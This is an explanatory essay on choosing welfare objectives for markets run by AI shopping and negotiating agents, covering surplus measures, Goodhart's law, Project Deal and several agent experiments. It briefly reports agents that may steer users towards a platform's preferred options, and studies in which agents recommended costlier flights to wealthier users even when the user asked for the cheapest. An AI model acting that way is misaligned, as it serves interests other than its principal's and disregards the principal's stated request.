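# Choosing a Welfare Objective for Markets of AI Agents, and How Its Measures Get Gamed

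## Agent markets and where an objective enters them

An agent market is a market in which AI agents do the searching, bargaining, buying or selling. An AI agent here is software that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out over many steps, such as comparing shops, haggling over a price or sending a payment, without a person directing each one. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, a term from economics. There can be principals on both sides of a trade. For example, a traveller may send an agent to find a hotel room, and the hotel may have an agent that answers.

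The designer of a market sets its rules, and the operator is the firm that runs the market and earns from it. Often one firm does both jobs. The welfare objective is the quantity that the designer wants to maximize across the whole market. It might be the total gains from trade, the welfare of the people whom the agents represent, or the position of whoever ends up worst off. A designer that is also the operator may simply try to maximize revenue.

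The consultancy Bain & Company estimated that agents accounted for about 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value in late 2026 (iProUP, *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday*, 2026). The payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders through its Link wallet between Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026), though counts of agent payments may not be reliable.

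### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose a shopper in the United States asks Muse, Meta's personal assistant, to find her a cabin suitcase for under $150. She has already connected Muse to Link, a digital wallet that holds her cards and bank accounts. Muse looks through shops, chooses a $90 case and sends Link a spend request with the amount and some context. According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for AI agent payments* (2026), Link releases no payment credentials until the user approves.

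With Muse, the shopper approves the amount in the chat. According to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026), the payment can then use her saved method at the more than one million merchants that accept Link. For any other shop, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the purchase she authorised. Muse does not receive her original card details in either case. The shop takes the payment over the ordinary card or bank networks, and the purchase appears in her Link history.

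The shopper is the principal and Muse is the agent. The designer is harder to identify because Meta, Stripe and the shop each set only part of the rules. Meta decides how Muse searches and what it shows the shopper, Stripe decides what requirements a payment must meet, and the shop decides whether an outside agent may check out at all.

Her approval also shows only that she accepted this suitcase at this price. She may never have seen the one she would have liked better. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* (2026) reported a Visa test of 22 AI models in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs. More than half of those failures involved products that did not match what the customer had asked for.

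### Five places where an objective gets in

The market's rules imply a welfare objective even if nobody in this chain has written one down. They determine who trades with whom, what the agent sees first, who pays, who gets help and who may take part, and each of these choices makes some outcomes more likely than others.

The matching rule settles who trades with whom when several pairings are possible. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two holidaymakers whose agents try to book the same accommodation for the same date. A first-come rule would give the booking to whoever has the faster agent, and an auction would give it to whoever will pay more. The paper sketches an arrangement in which one agent gives way and the other compensates it in a virtual currency, which the first agent can spend on a request that matters more to its user. All three rules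 are workable, and each amounts to a view about who ought to get the booking.

The point is clearer in markets where both sides have preferences, such as hiring. In 1962, the economists David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for these markets called deferred acceptance. In the simplest case, with one post per employer, every worker applies to the job she ranks highest. Each employer holds on to the best applicant so far and rejects the others. Rejected workers apply to the next job on their lists, and employers may drop the applicant they were holding for a better one. The process stops when no rejected worker has a job left to apply to. The outcome is stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their final matches. A market can have several stable outcomes, and this procedure produces the one that is best for every worker and worst for every employer.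 If employers make the offers instead, it produces the one that is best for every employer and worst for every worker. A designer who chooses which side proposes therefore also chooses whose welfare comes first, though they may regard the choice as a technical detail.

Ranking does the same for the order in which offers appear. Say the shopper would pay up to $130 for the $90 suitcase and up to $150 for another that costs $140. She gains $40 from the cheaper case and $10 from the more expensive one. The operator collects 5% of the price of the cheaper case ($4.50) and 12% of the price of the other ($16.80). Sorting by her gain puts the $90 case first, while sorting by the operator's income puts the $140 case first. She might well approve either, since both leave her better off than no suitcase.

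The scope for this depends on whose agent she uses. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which carry a user's instructions from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers for use on its own site. The platform's agent requires little effort from the user and has access to better data. But it may steer her towards the platform's preferred options or never check other platforms. Her own agent should follow her wishes more closely, but the platform can slow it down or block it.

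Fees determine which trades are worth making, and for whom. Muse is free to use, and Meta hopes to cover its running costs from transaction fees, according to Landymore. A percentage fee gives an operator a reason to favour expensive goods, whereas a flat fee makes small purchases not worthwhile. Fees can also do more than raise income. The network company Cloudflare lets website owners charge agents for crawling their pages, and Shahidi and colleagues see in this the economist Arthur Pigou's reasoning that people should pay for the costs they impose on others. A designer who sets a fee equal to that cost has a quite different objective from one who charges as much as users will pay, even if the two fees are the same amount.

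A subsidy tilts the market towards whatever it makes cheaper. Stripe offers free protection on eligible purchases by agents, at first only through Muse, which makes buying through an agent more attractive. Exame lists accidental damage, loss and a later fall in price among the things the protection may cover. Another common subsidy is a free basic agent, funded by customers who pay for a premium version. The quality of the free version matters a lot, since Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. A designer who cared most about the worst-off would put the money into better agents for people who cannot afford them, while one who cared about the number of transactions would spend it on the people who place the most additional orders per dollar, who are probably not the same people.

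The last point is admission, or which agents a business lets in. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop in September 2026, saying that an unauthorised agent violated its conditions of use. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* (2026) reports that United Airlines prohibits third-party agents from tasks such as booking a flight, while Walmart plans to admit Muse within limits that Walmart sets. NDTV Profit reports that Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy.

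An observer cannot tell from these bans alone which objective they serve. Retailers point to fraud and to the difficulty of knowing whether a customer approved an order, both of which concern the customer's welfare. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also indicated that the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms, which suggests that revenue is also a factor. According to Shahidi and colleagues, platforms see agent providers as outsiders who profit from data without paying to produce it, while agent providers see the platforms as trying to monopolise access. One of the paper's five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, as the paper discloses.

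### Designed and spontaneous agent economies

If every rule carries an objective, it matters whether anyone chose the rules together. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classify agent economies by origin and by permeability. People may build an agent economy intentionally, or it may emerge as a side effect of everybody adopting agents. Permeability is their term for how much events in the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. A test environment in which agents trade play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. An economy that is emergent and fully permeable is, in practice, just AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

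They think the economy is heading toward that last combination unless somebody intervenes. The suitcase purchase fits it well, because the agent spent real dollars in ordinary shops under rules that Meta, Stripe and each retailer wrote separately. They worry partly about speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and in a permeable agent economy a similar failure could spread to everyone else before a person had time to react. A separate currency for agents might slow the spread, but an agent completely cut off from the human economy could not buy anyone a suitcase. Amazon can close its own shop to agents, but no single firm can choose how permeable the whole economy is, because that also depends on what all the others do.

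For contrast, they describe an agent market designed around a stated aim. Every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, which the users' agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, as does the envy test used to judge success: at the end, no user should prefer another user's bundle of resources and leftover currency to their own. The designer starts with this objective and chooses rules to achieve it, but the rules may not achieve it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that the auction ignores people who have no agent.

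The spontaneous economy doesn't lack objectives, then. It has a great many, and no one has reconciled them.

### Why agents make more designs possible

Auctioning everything, or using a matching procedure that needs a complete ranking of all the alternatives, takes more effort than most people will put up with. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect agents to matter for market design. They start from transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side delivers. Agents could do much of this work very cheaply. They also make it easier to find out what people want, hold them to commitments and verify who they are, which makes practical some mechanisms that economists have admired mainly on paper.

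Their leading example is deferred acceptance, which relies on participants ranking their options. Few people could rank thousands of jobs or houses. A home buyer may care about commute, schools, noise, light, layout and resale value without knowing how she weighs them. An agent could build the ranking for her from a description in her own words, or by noticing that she keeps going back to houses near parks. Agents could also ask questions that a person would rather not be seen asking. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer. If both sides commit their agents beforehand to ask every lawful question and pass on only the relevant answers, the employer can't infer anything about the applicant from the question.

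They made these predictions while the technology was still immature, and they say the net welfare effects "remain an empirical question" rather than claiming that a larger choice of designs leads to a better outcome. One difficulty is that people can each be right to use an agent and still be worse off as a group. When applying for a job takes no effort, for example, employers get so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right person. Agents may also change how the gains are divided. An agent that tells sellers exactly what its principal likes may get her a better-suited product but at a higher price, and firms may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. Some modesty is also warranted because many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it largely didn't.

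### Objective, proxy and reward

Answering an empirical question about welfare requires measuring welfare, which payment records don't show. In the suitcase example, suppose the objective is the shopper's gain, which is $40 from the $90 case and $10 from the $140 case. Those gains depend on the most she would have paid, but Link's records contain only a price, a merchant and an approval. A designer who needs a measure will therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare. The value of completed orders is a popular proxy, but in this case it ranks the $140 purchase higher even though the shopper gained less from it.

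A participant's reward is what it gets from the trade. The seller gets the price minus the fee, the operator gets the fee, and the shopper gets the suitcase. Participants respond to their own rewards, and a percentage fee gives the operator no stake in the shopper's $40, whatever the market's official objective.

People often confuse the objective, the proxy and the reward. Commentators who take a company's record agent orders as good news for consumers are treating the proxy as the objective. A designer who assumes that sellers will work towards the market's goal because it has been announced is treating the objective as the reward. Designers also attach the reward to the proxy on purpose, and this step has the largest consequences. If a platform pays a bonus for each completed order, participants have reason to produce completed orders, whether or not buyers need what was ordered.

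The classic warning about this is Goodhart's law, which comes from central banking. Goodhart (2006) restates it as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The British economist Charles Goodhart first made the remark, half as a joke, in a 1975 paper on monetary policy for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. The British monetary authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of the 1975 paper, calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" (Goodhart, 1984). Some weakening of the old statistical relationships was to be expected in years of oil shocks and high inflation, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the quantities policymakers had chosen as targets.

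His law concerns what happens after a designer chooses a measure. The value of completed orders might track shoppers' gains quite well in the month when the designer adopts it, but stop doing so a year later because sellers, operators and agents have all had time to respond to it.

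## Total surplus and whose gains it counts

Economists most often judge a market by its total surplus, the sum of the buyer's and seller's surplus across every trade. The buyer's surplus is her willingness to pay, the most money she would give up for the good, minus the price. The seller's surplus is the price minus his cost, which for a second-hand item is the least he would accept for it.

Suppose a folding bike is worth $80 to a buyer and $30 to its owner. At a price of $65, the buyer gains $15 and the seller gains $35. At $38, the buyer gains $42 and the seller gains $8. The total surplus is $50 at any price p, because p cancels out: (80 − p) + (p − 30) = 50. A designer who maximises total surplus therefore has no reason to prefer either price.

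The $80 and $30 are made up, but the two prices come from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. The same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model acted for the seller, and for $38 when a weaker one did.

Total surplus does register other things that go wrong. If the two agents fail to agree, $50 is lost. If a third person would have paid $100 but her agent never found the listing, $20 is lost, even though the buyer and seller are both content. (All of this assumes that an agent's bids reflect what its principal wants.)

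The case for maximising total surplus rests on three claims: that competitive markets tend to produce a large surplus, that a larger surplus is an improvement even if some people are worse off, and that taxes are the right way to change how it is divided.

### The first welfare theorem

According to the first welfare theorem, the outcome of a perfectly competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The proof starts from the fact that, at the market's prices, everyone has bought the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford. If one person preferred another allocation and everyone else liked it at least as much, that person could not have afforded her new bundle, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle would cost at least as much as their current one, since otherwise they could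 have bought it and had money left for something better. The new allocation would therefore cost more in total than all the goods in the economy are worth, so there are not enough goods to provide it.

Pareto efficiency and maximum total surplus are different ideas, but they coincide if people's valuations of a good don't depend on how much money they have. If a bike stays with an owner who values it at $30 while someone else would pay $80, both would be better off trading at a price in between. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) point out in *Redistribution through Markets* that an efficient allocation in this setting is one that maximises total willingness to pay.

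The theorem's conditions are demanding. No one must be able to influence prices, everyone must know what is on offer and how good it is, there must be a market for everything people care about, and trades must not harm outsiders. Two agents haggling over a bike violate the first condition, because each can influence the price. In 1986, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, the outcome is generally inefficient, and a government that knows no more than the traders could improve on it.

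A defender of total surplus can accept all this. The theorem describes one way to get a large surplus, and where it doesn't apply, the designer can use an auction, publish better information or make it easier for agents to search. This seems right to me only if the designer actually does these things, because without the theorem's conditions a market left alone may fall far short of the maximum. Even when every condition holds, the theorem doesn't address how the surplus is divided, and an economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient.

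### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Most changes to a market's rules hurt somebody. Switching from first-come booking to an auction, for example, hurts people with fast agents. The Pareto principle does not settle whether such a change is an improvement. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a looser test. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not have paid the winners enough to give it up. Neither test requires anyone to pay, so economists also speak of a "potential Pareto improvement", as Feldman notes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*.

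Adding up willingness to pay is closely related to these tests, and it ranks the bike's two prices equally for the same reason. Raising the price from $38 to $65 gives the seller $27 and costs the buyer $27, so the seller could compensate the buyer only by handing back the full $27.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* sets out the main objection to compensation tests as a dilemma. If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone gains and the ordinary Pareto principle is enough to justify the change. If they don't, the losers remain worse off, even though the winners could have paid them. The tests also tend to favour the rich, who can offer more for what they want. Total surplus gives a dollar the same weight whoever holds it.

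The usual reply is that people who lose from one change will gain from another, so over many changes almost everybody comes out ahead. Wight (2017), in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, adds that a society needs basic institutions of justice, transparency and accountability before the Kaldor-Hicks approach is ethically palatable. The reply works best when losses fall roughly at random. In an agent market they may not, since a person with a weak agent could do slightly worse on every purchase.

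The tests can also contradict themselves, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last room in a hotel. Ann has only $60 to spare, but if she held the booking she wouldn't give it up for less than $120. Ben values the room at $100 whether or not he holds the booking. If Ann holds it, she can offer Ben at most $60 to leave it with her, which is less than the $100 he would want, so Hicks's test approves giving it to Ben. But once Ben holds it, he would pay at most $100 to keep it and Ann would want $120 to drop her claim, so the test approves giving it back to Ann.

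The contradiction arises because the room is expensive relative to what Ann has. For a $12 purchase, the most she would pay and the least she would accept should be nearly the same. Dworczak and colleagues assume a market small enough that trading in it barely changes anyone's wealth. That assumption is reasonable for second-hand goods, but much less so for jobs or housing. University of Utah economists Glick and Lozada argue that legal scholars who claim to follow Kaldor and Hicks in fact rely on the older idea of surplus, which Glick and Lozada consider even more deficient than Kaldor and Hicks's approach. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cost-benefit analysts and several branches of economics commonly use such criteria.

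### Leaving redistribution to taxes

If the losers deserve help, the standard view in law and economics is that the tax system should provide it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) give the classic argument in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. Suppose high earners pay 30% of their income in tax, and society wants them to give up another 1% for the poor. It could adopt an inefficient legal rule that takes this 1% from them, or keep the efficient rule and raise the tax to 31%. High earners lose 31 cents of each additional dollar in both cases, so they have the same incentive to work, but the inefficient rule also wastes resources.

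Kaplow and Shavell's longer example concerns liability for accidents. A rule that makes rich people pay more than the harm they cause, and poor people less, leads the rich to take too much care and the poor too little, which in the example wastes $250 per person. Kaplow and Shavell replace this rule with a uniform one and adjust taxes so that people at every income level are exactly as well off as before. The government then collects $8,250 per person instead of $8,000, and can use the extra $250 to make everyone better off.

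The same reasoning applies to a marketplace. A minimum price of $70 for bikes would help a seller whose buyer would pay $80. But it would prevent a sale to a buyer who would pay only $60, and $30 of gains would be lost. A cash transfer would help poor sellers without blocking that sale.

Critics object that the redistributive taxes are never enacted. Liscow (2022) argues for considering what redistribution is politically realistic, and surveys suggest that people prefer to redistribute through legal rules rather than redistribute the same amount through taxes. Others have argued that passing any tax law takes substantial effort, or that many legal changes since about 1990 hurt poorer people without an offsetting change in taxes.

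Weisbach (2024, *Redistribution with Political Constraints*) answers that US taxes and transfers have become much more progressive over several decades, though he accepts that nobody can prove the adjustment was large enough. He also thinks redistributive legal rules would be a bad idea even if taxes did not adjust, because allowing rules to favour the poor also allows them to favour the rich. If one government writes rules that favour the poor and the next offsets them with other rules that favour the rich, the redistribution cancels out while the waste from both sets of rules adds up.

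The argument also has exceptions that its supporters accept. *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* (Goldin and Liscow, 2026) lists several, including tax evasion, preferences that vary with income, and incentives that people don't notice. For example, if high earners overlook a small charge built into a market's rules, the charge may reduce their work less than an equally large tax would.

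Dworczak and colleagues find that when wider redistribution isn't available and sellers are much poorer than buyers, the competitive price is not always best. The designer can charge buyers more than sellers receive and share the difference among the sellers as a fixed payment for taking part. This reduces the number of trades, and the payment attracts people who join only to collect it. That problem would be especially serious where anyone can easily create another agent.

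Relying on taxes to redistribute gains has a more basic limit in agent markets, because an income tax responds to income, and the seller who got $38 for his bike may be no poorer than the one who got $65. Kaplow and Shavell say they are discussing the overall distribution of income, not what anyone deserves to be paid. Their argument also concerns rules that waste resources, but giving both sides equally good agents might change the price without preventing any trades. The only waste would then be the additional cost of running the better model.

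### Counting only some of the gains

A designer who does care about how gains are divided can leave some people's gains out of the total. A strict consumer-welfare standard, which comes from competition law, counts only buyers' gains. Suppose two firms that refurbish bikes merge. Their cost per bike falls from $30 to $20, but with less competition they raise the price from $38 to $65. For a buyer who would pay $80, total surplus rises from $50 to $60, so the merger passes a total-surplus test. But it fails the consumer-welfare standard because the buyer's share falls from $42 to $15.

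Canadian law had a version of this conflict from 1986, according to The Conversation's *Canada's competition laws just changed*. *Changes to Canadian Competition Law* (Akman, 2023) explains that the efficiencies defence allowed an anticompetitive merger to proceed if the firms could prove that its efficiency gains outweighed and offset the harm to competition. Anthony Durocher of the Competition Bureau testified that mergers went through even when the bureau could prove that prices would rise (openparliament.ca). Parliament repealed the defence in December 2023.

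The standard makes sense when the buyers are households and the sellers are large firms. It fits a second-hand market badly, since both sides are ordinary people and the same person may sell a bike and buy a lamp on the same day. There it would favour the $38 price simply because that price benefits the buyer.

Another option is to count only what the human principals gain, and treat the profits of the operator and the model suppliers as costs. Suppose the buyer and seller each pay $3 to use an agent that costs its supplier $1 to run, and the seller also pays the operator a $4 fee for a service that costs $1 to provide. The two agents and the operator's service use $3 of real resources, so total surplus is $47. The principals keep $40, and the other $7 is profit.

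| Price and operator's fee | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Firms' profit | Total surplus | Principals' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $38, fee $4 | $39 | $1 | $7 | $47 | $40 |
| $65, fee $4 | $12 | $28 | $7 | $47 | $40 |
| $65, fee $10 | $12 | $22 | $13 | $47 | $34 |

Raising the fee to $10 leaves total surplus unchanged but takes $6 from the principals. So the narrower objective, unlike total surplus, gives a designer a reason to resist high fees even when they don't stop people trading. The narrower objective is still the same at a price of $38 as at $65, because the buyer and the seller are both principals.

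The obvious complaint is that profits go to people too, and that nobody will build a marketplace or a better model if every dollar of profit counts as a loss. A designer can partly address this by requiring that fees cover firms' costs, including a return on their investment. She can also choose an intermediate objective, like the one in *Redistributive allocation mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2024), which models a designer who maximises a combination of revenue and participants' surplus, with a separate weight on each. The choice is harder when the principal is itself a company, such as a hotel, because its gains are also somebody's profits.

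### Project Deal

Anthropic ran its experiment in December 2025 and published it in April 2026. It recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack without consulting anyone.

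Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know about this difference, or which market was real, until they had completed a survey. The real market used only Opus, and people met afterwards to exchange the goods. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

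The comparison between models comes mainly from the two mixed markets. People completed about 2.07 more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did (p = 0.001, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the models made no difference). For the 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A lab-grown ruby, for example, sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

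Using all 782 deals from the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both effects are statistically significant and sizeable relative to the median price of $12 and the mean of $20.05. An Opus agent's items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but this result just missed significance (p = 0.057).

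Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to whether its items sold or what it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

Because the experiment assigned models at random, the people who got Haiku did not choose it and were not worse at describing what they wanted, so the model is the likely cause of the difference. The price estimates are a little less certain than the count of deals, because they include only items that sold, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities. The pilot can't provide a figure for other markets, because its participants were colleagues who volunteered and spent money their employer had given them, and no professional seller was trying to exploit their agents. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest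 in the finding that the more capable one gets better deals.

### Model quality moves gains between principals

When a deal would have happened anyway, the $2.68 that a better agent wins for a seller comes from the buyer, so total surplus doesn't change. The additional deals Opus agents made may be new gains from trade, or they may be deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The real market, which was all-Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199, so there is no sign that better agents increased the total number of deals. But this is weak evidence, because one of those three was also all-Opus.

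A newer benchmark shows the same pattern with more models. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models run a simulated business for a year, which includes haggling with suppliers. Its negotiation score is the share of the bargaining range that the model keeps, and accepting the supplier's opening quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.596. Of the 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers that reached a conclusion, only 73 ended without a deal, so in the concluded negotiations the models differed almost entirely in how they divided the gains. The count leaves out the 10.9% of negotiations that a model opened and never returned to, where some gains may have been lost altogether.

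Capability isn't the only thing that affects how buyer and seller split the surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that the split also varies with the company that made the model, and that the three companies it compares differ in kind as well as degree. The AI agents also split the surplus more evenly than bargaining theory predicts. When delay was much more costly for the buyer, AI buyers got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. They got 70.9% when delay was much more costly for the seller, though theory predicted about 91%. Handing a negotiation to AI may therefore help whichever side has the weaker position.

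*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) counts Project Deal among the early evidence that people with weaker agents lose predictably. It discusses two remedies others have proposed, a baseline service for everyone and a credential that lets agents deal only with agents of similar ability, and treats neither as an easy solution. It also leaves open whether this inequality is worse than what people already face on online platforms. Agents might reduce the power those platforms have over their users. A designer who looked only at total surplus would have little reason to try either remedy, and some reason to avoid the credential, because it rules out trades between people with unequal agents.

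### Satisfaction did not reveal the loss

In Anthropic's survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.217 points higher for Opus deals, also on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.378).

Participants also ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This split could easily be chance (p = 0.345), but it doesn't show that people were indifferent. With 28 people, at least 20 had to be on one side to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the test would usually miss a true preference of 60 to 40. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence of indifference, since the two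 averages are almost identical.

The response may have been weak partly because the stakes were small. Participants averaged about five deals each in the real market, so an advantage of roughly $2.50 per deal comes to less than $15, and someone could reasonably care more about getting a lamp she liked. But the survey also showed participants their results from all four markets side by side, which ordinary customers never see. In an ordinary marketplace, the bike sells only once. A seller who gets $38 for a bike he would have sold for $30 gains from the deal and may well rate it highly, and neither he nor the designer learns that another agent would have got him $65.

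## What an agent's choices reveal about its principal

Market records don't show what a trade was worth to each side, so economists usually infer it from people's choices. This method, called revealed preference, assumes that the chooser is also the one whose welfare is at stake, but in an agent market the chooser is software acting for a principal.

### From a person's choices to an agent's

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the idea in 1938. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Her choices are consistent if she never reveals the opposite at other prices. In symbols, if she buys x at prices p and a different bundle y at prices q, and p·x ≥ p·y, then consistency requires q·x > q·y.

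Suppose lunches and films both cost $10, and a buyer spends $60 on four lunches and two films. She could have had two lunches and four films for the same money, so she reveals a preference for the bundle with more lunches. Later, lunches fall to $8 and films rise to $12. If she now spends $64 on two lunches and four films, she contradicts herself, because she could have bought her old bundle for $56.

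Hendrik Houthakker and Sydney Afriat later showed that if a list of purchases contains no contradictions, even indirect ones that run through several bundles, some utility function (a numerical ranking of the bundles) explains every purchase. Welfare economics adds the assumption that this ranking also measures how well off each bundle would make the person. But the result holds for any such list, whoever or whatever made the purchases, so it doesn't establish whose ranking it is.

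There are more steps between preference and purchase when an agent does the buying. The principal puts part of her preference into an instruction, which the agent interprets using whatever else it knows about her. The agent sees some of the options on the market and chooses one, and the choice leads to an outcome that she may or may not like. A designer who infers her preference from the choice has to assume that no step lost or added anything, but experiments have found problems at nearly every step.

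### Putting a preference into words

People leave things out of instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. She wanted to avoid that but didn't think to say so.

An experiment tested whether people do better by showing an agent their past choices than by giving it written instructions. In it, 267 adults in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain sum against an 80% chance of a larger one. Each then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's choices in 13 new pairs, once from the old choices and once from the instructions.

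Claude matched 65% of the new answers with no information about the person, 71% with instructions, and 74% with past choices. Two past choices were enough to do as well as the instructions, provided they did not come from the easy questions, which nearly everyone answers the same way.

The problem seems to be how people write instructions, not instructions themselves. When Claude wrote them after seeing a person's 13 choices, the match rate rose to 73%. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones. Past choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people who often violated expected utility theory, the standard account in which a person weighs the value of each payoff by its probability. Each additional violation lowered the match rate by 4.1 points with instructions and 2.6 points with past choices. These people may have more complicated preferences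 that they can act on but can't describe.

This is fairly limited evidence for favoring past choices over instructions. Lotteries have few attributes compared with houses or jobs, and 28% of the participants did better with instructions. The test also counts an agent as right when it chooses what the person would have chosen, so an agent that copies her mistakes scores as well as one that identifies what she wants.

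The results were similar with GPT-5.4, except when a person's instructions and past choices conflicted. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two people with the same history and instructions could therefore end up with different purchases because they use different models.

### What the agent adds to the request

An agent also fills gaps in an instruction with guesses about the person. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) invented 32 users who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, and let agents read their profiles or email inboxes. The users made identical requests, such as help travelling to a meeting in Chicago. The agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Prices never changed, so an agent could affect what a user would pay only through its recommendations.

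The experiment tested 13 models from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3.5 families on flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area where they gave enough valid answers. For three of the models, the table shows the gap between the average price of the options recommended to wealthy users and to low-income users.

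| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when the user asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |

The gaps in the first two columns are not necessarily mistakes. A wealthy traveller may well want a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their data can't settle whether she would be worse off. The gap in the last column is harder to justify. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users. It may have treated "cheapest" as the cheapest flight that the user would find comfortable. Stating a price limit as a number brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

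Hiding information from the agent narrowed the gap only when the right information was hidden. Hiding the financial part of the profile reduced the gap on flights to between about $10 and $20 for the capable models. Hiding employment instead raised GPT-5.5's gap on insurance by 40%, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial details it could still see. When agents could see only the inbox, about a third of the average gap on flights remained.

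These were invented users in single exchanges, so the dollar figures may not carry over to real customers, but the problem for revealed preference doesn't depend on the exact figures. If wealthy people's agents book more expensive flights, a designer can't tell from the bookings alone whether wealthy people care more about comfort or the agents merely assumed they do. If the agents did assume it, a later agent that learns from those bookings as "past choices" would mistake the assumption for evidence of what wealthy people prefer.

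### Options the agent never considered

Samuelson's inference needs the rejected bundle to have been a real alternative. An agent that never looks at an option hasn't rejected it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and each customer wants a few items and one or two amenities. A customer's gain is V × F − P, where P is the price paid, V is twice the average price of what she wants, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If V is $40 and she pays $18, she gains $22 when the order meets every requirement but loses $18 when even one item is missing.

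The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible gain for customers. With an ordinary search tool, agents did worse when they got more results. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. The customers' preferences stayed the same, so the difference came from what the agents saw and how they handled it.

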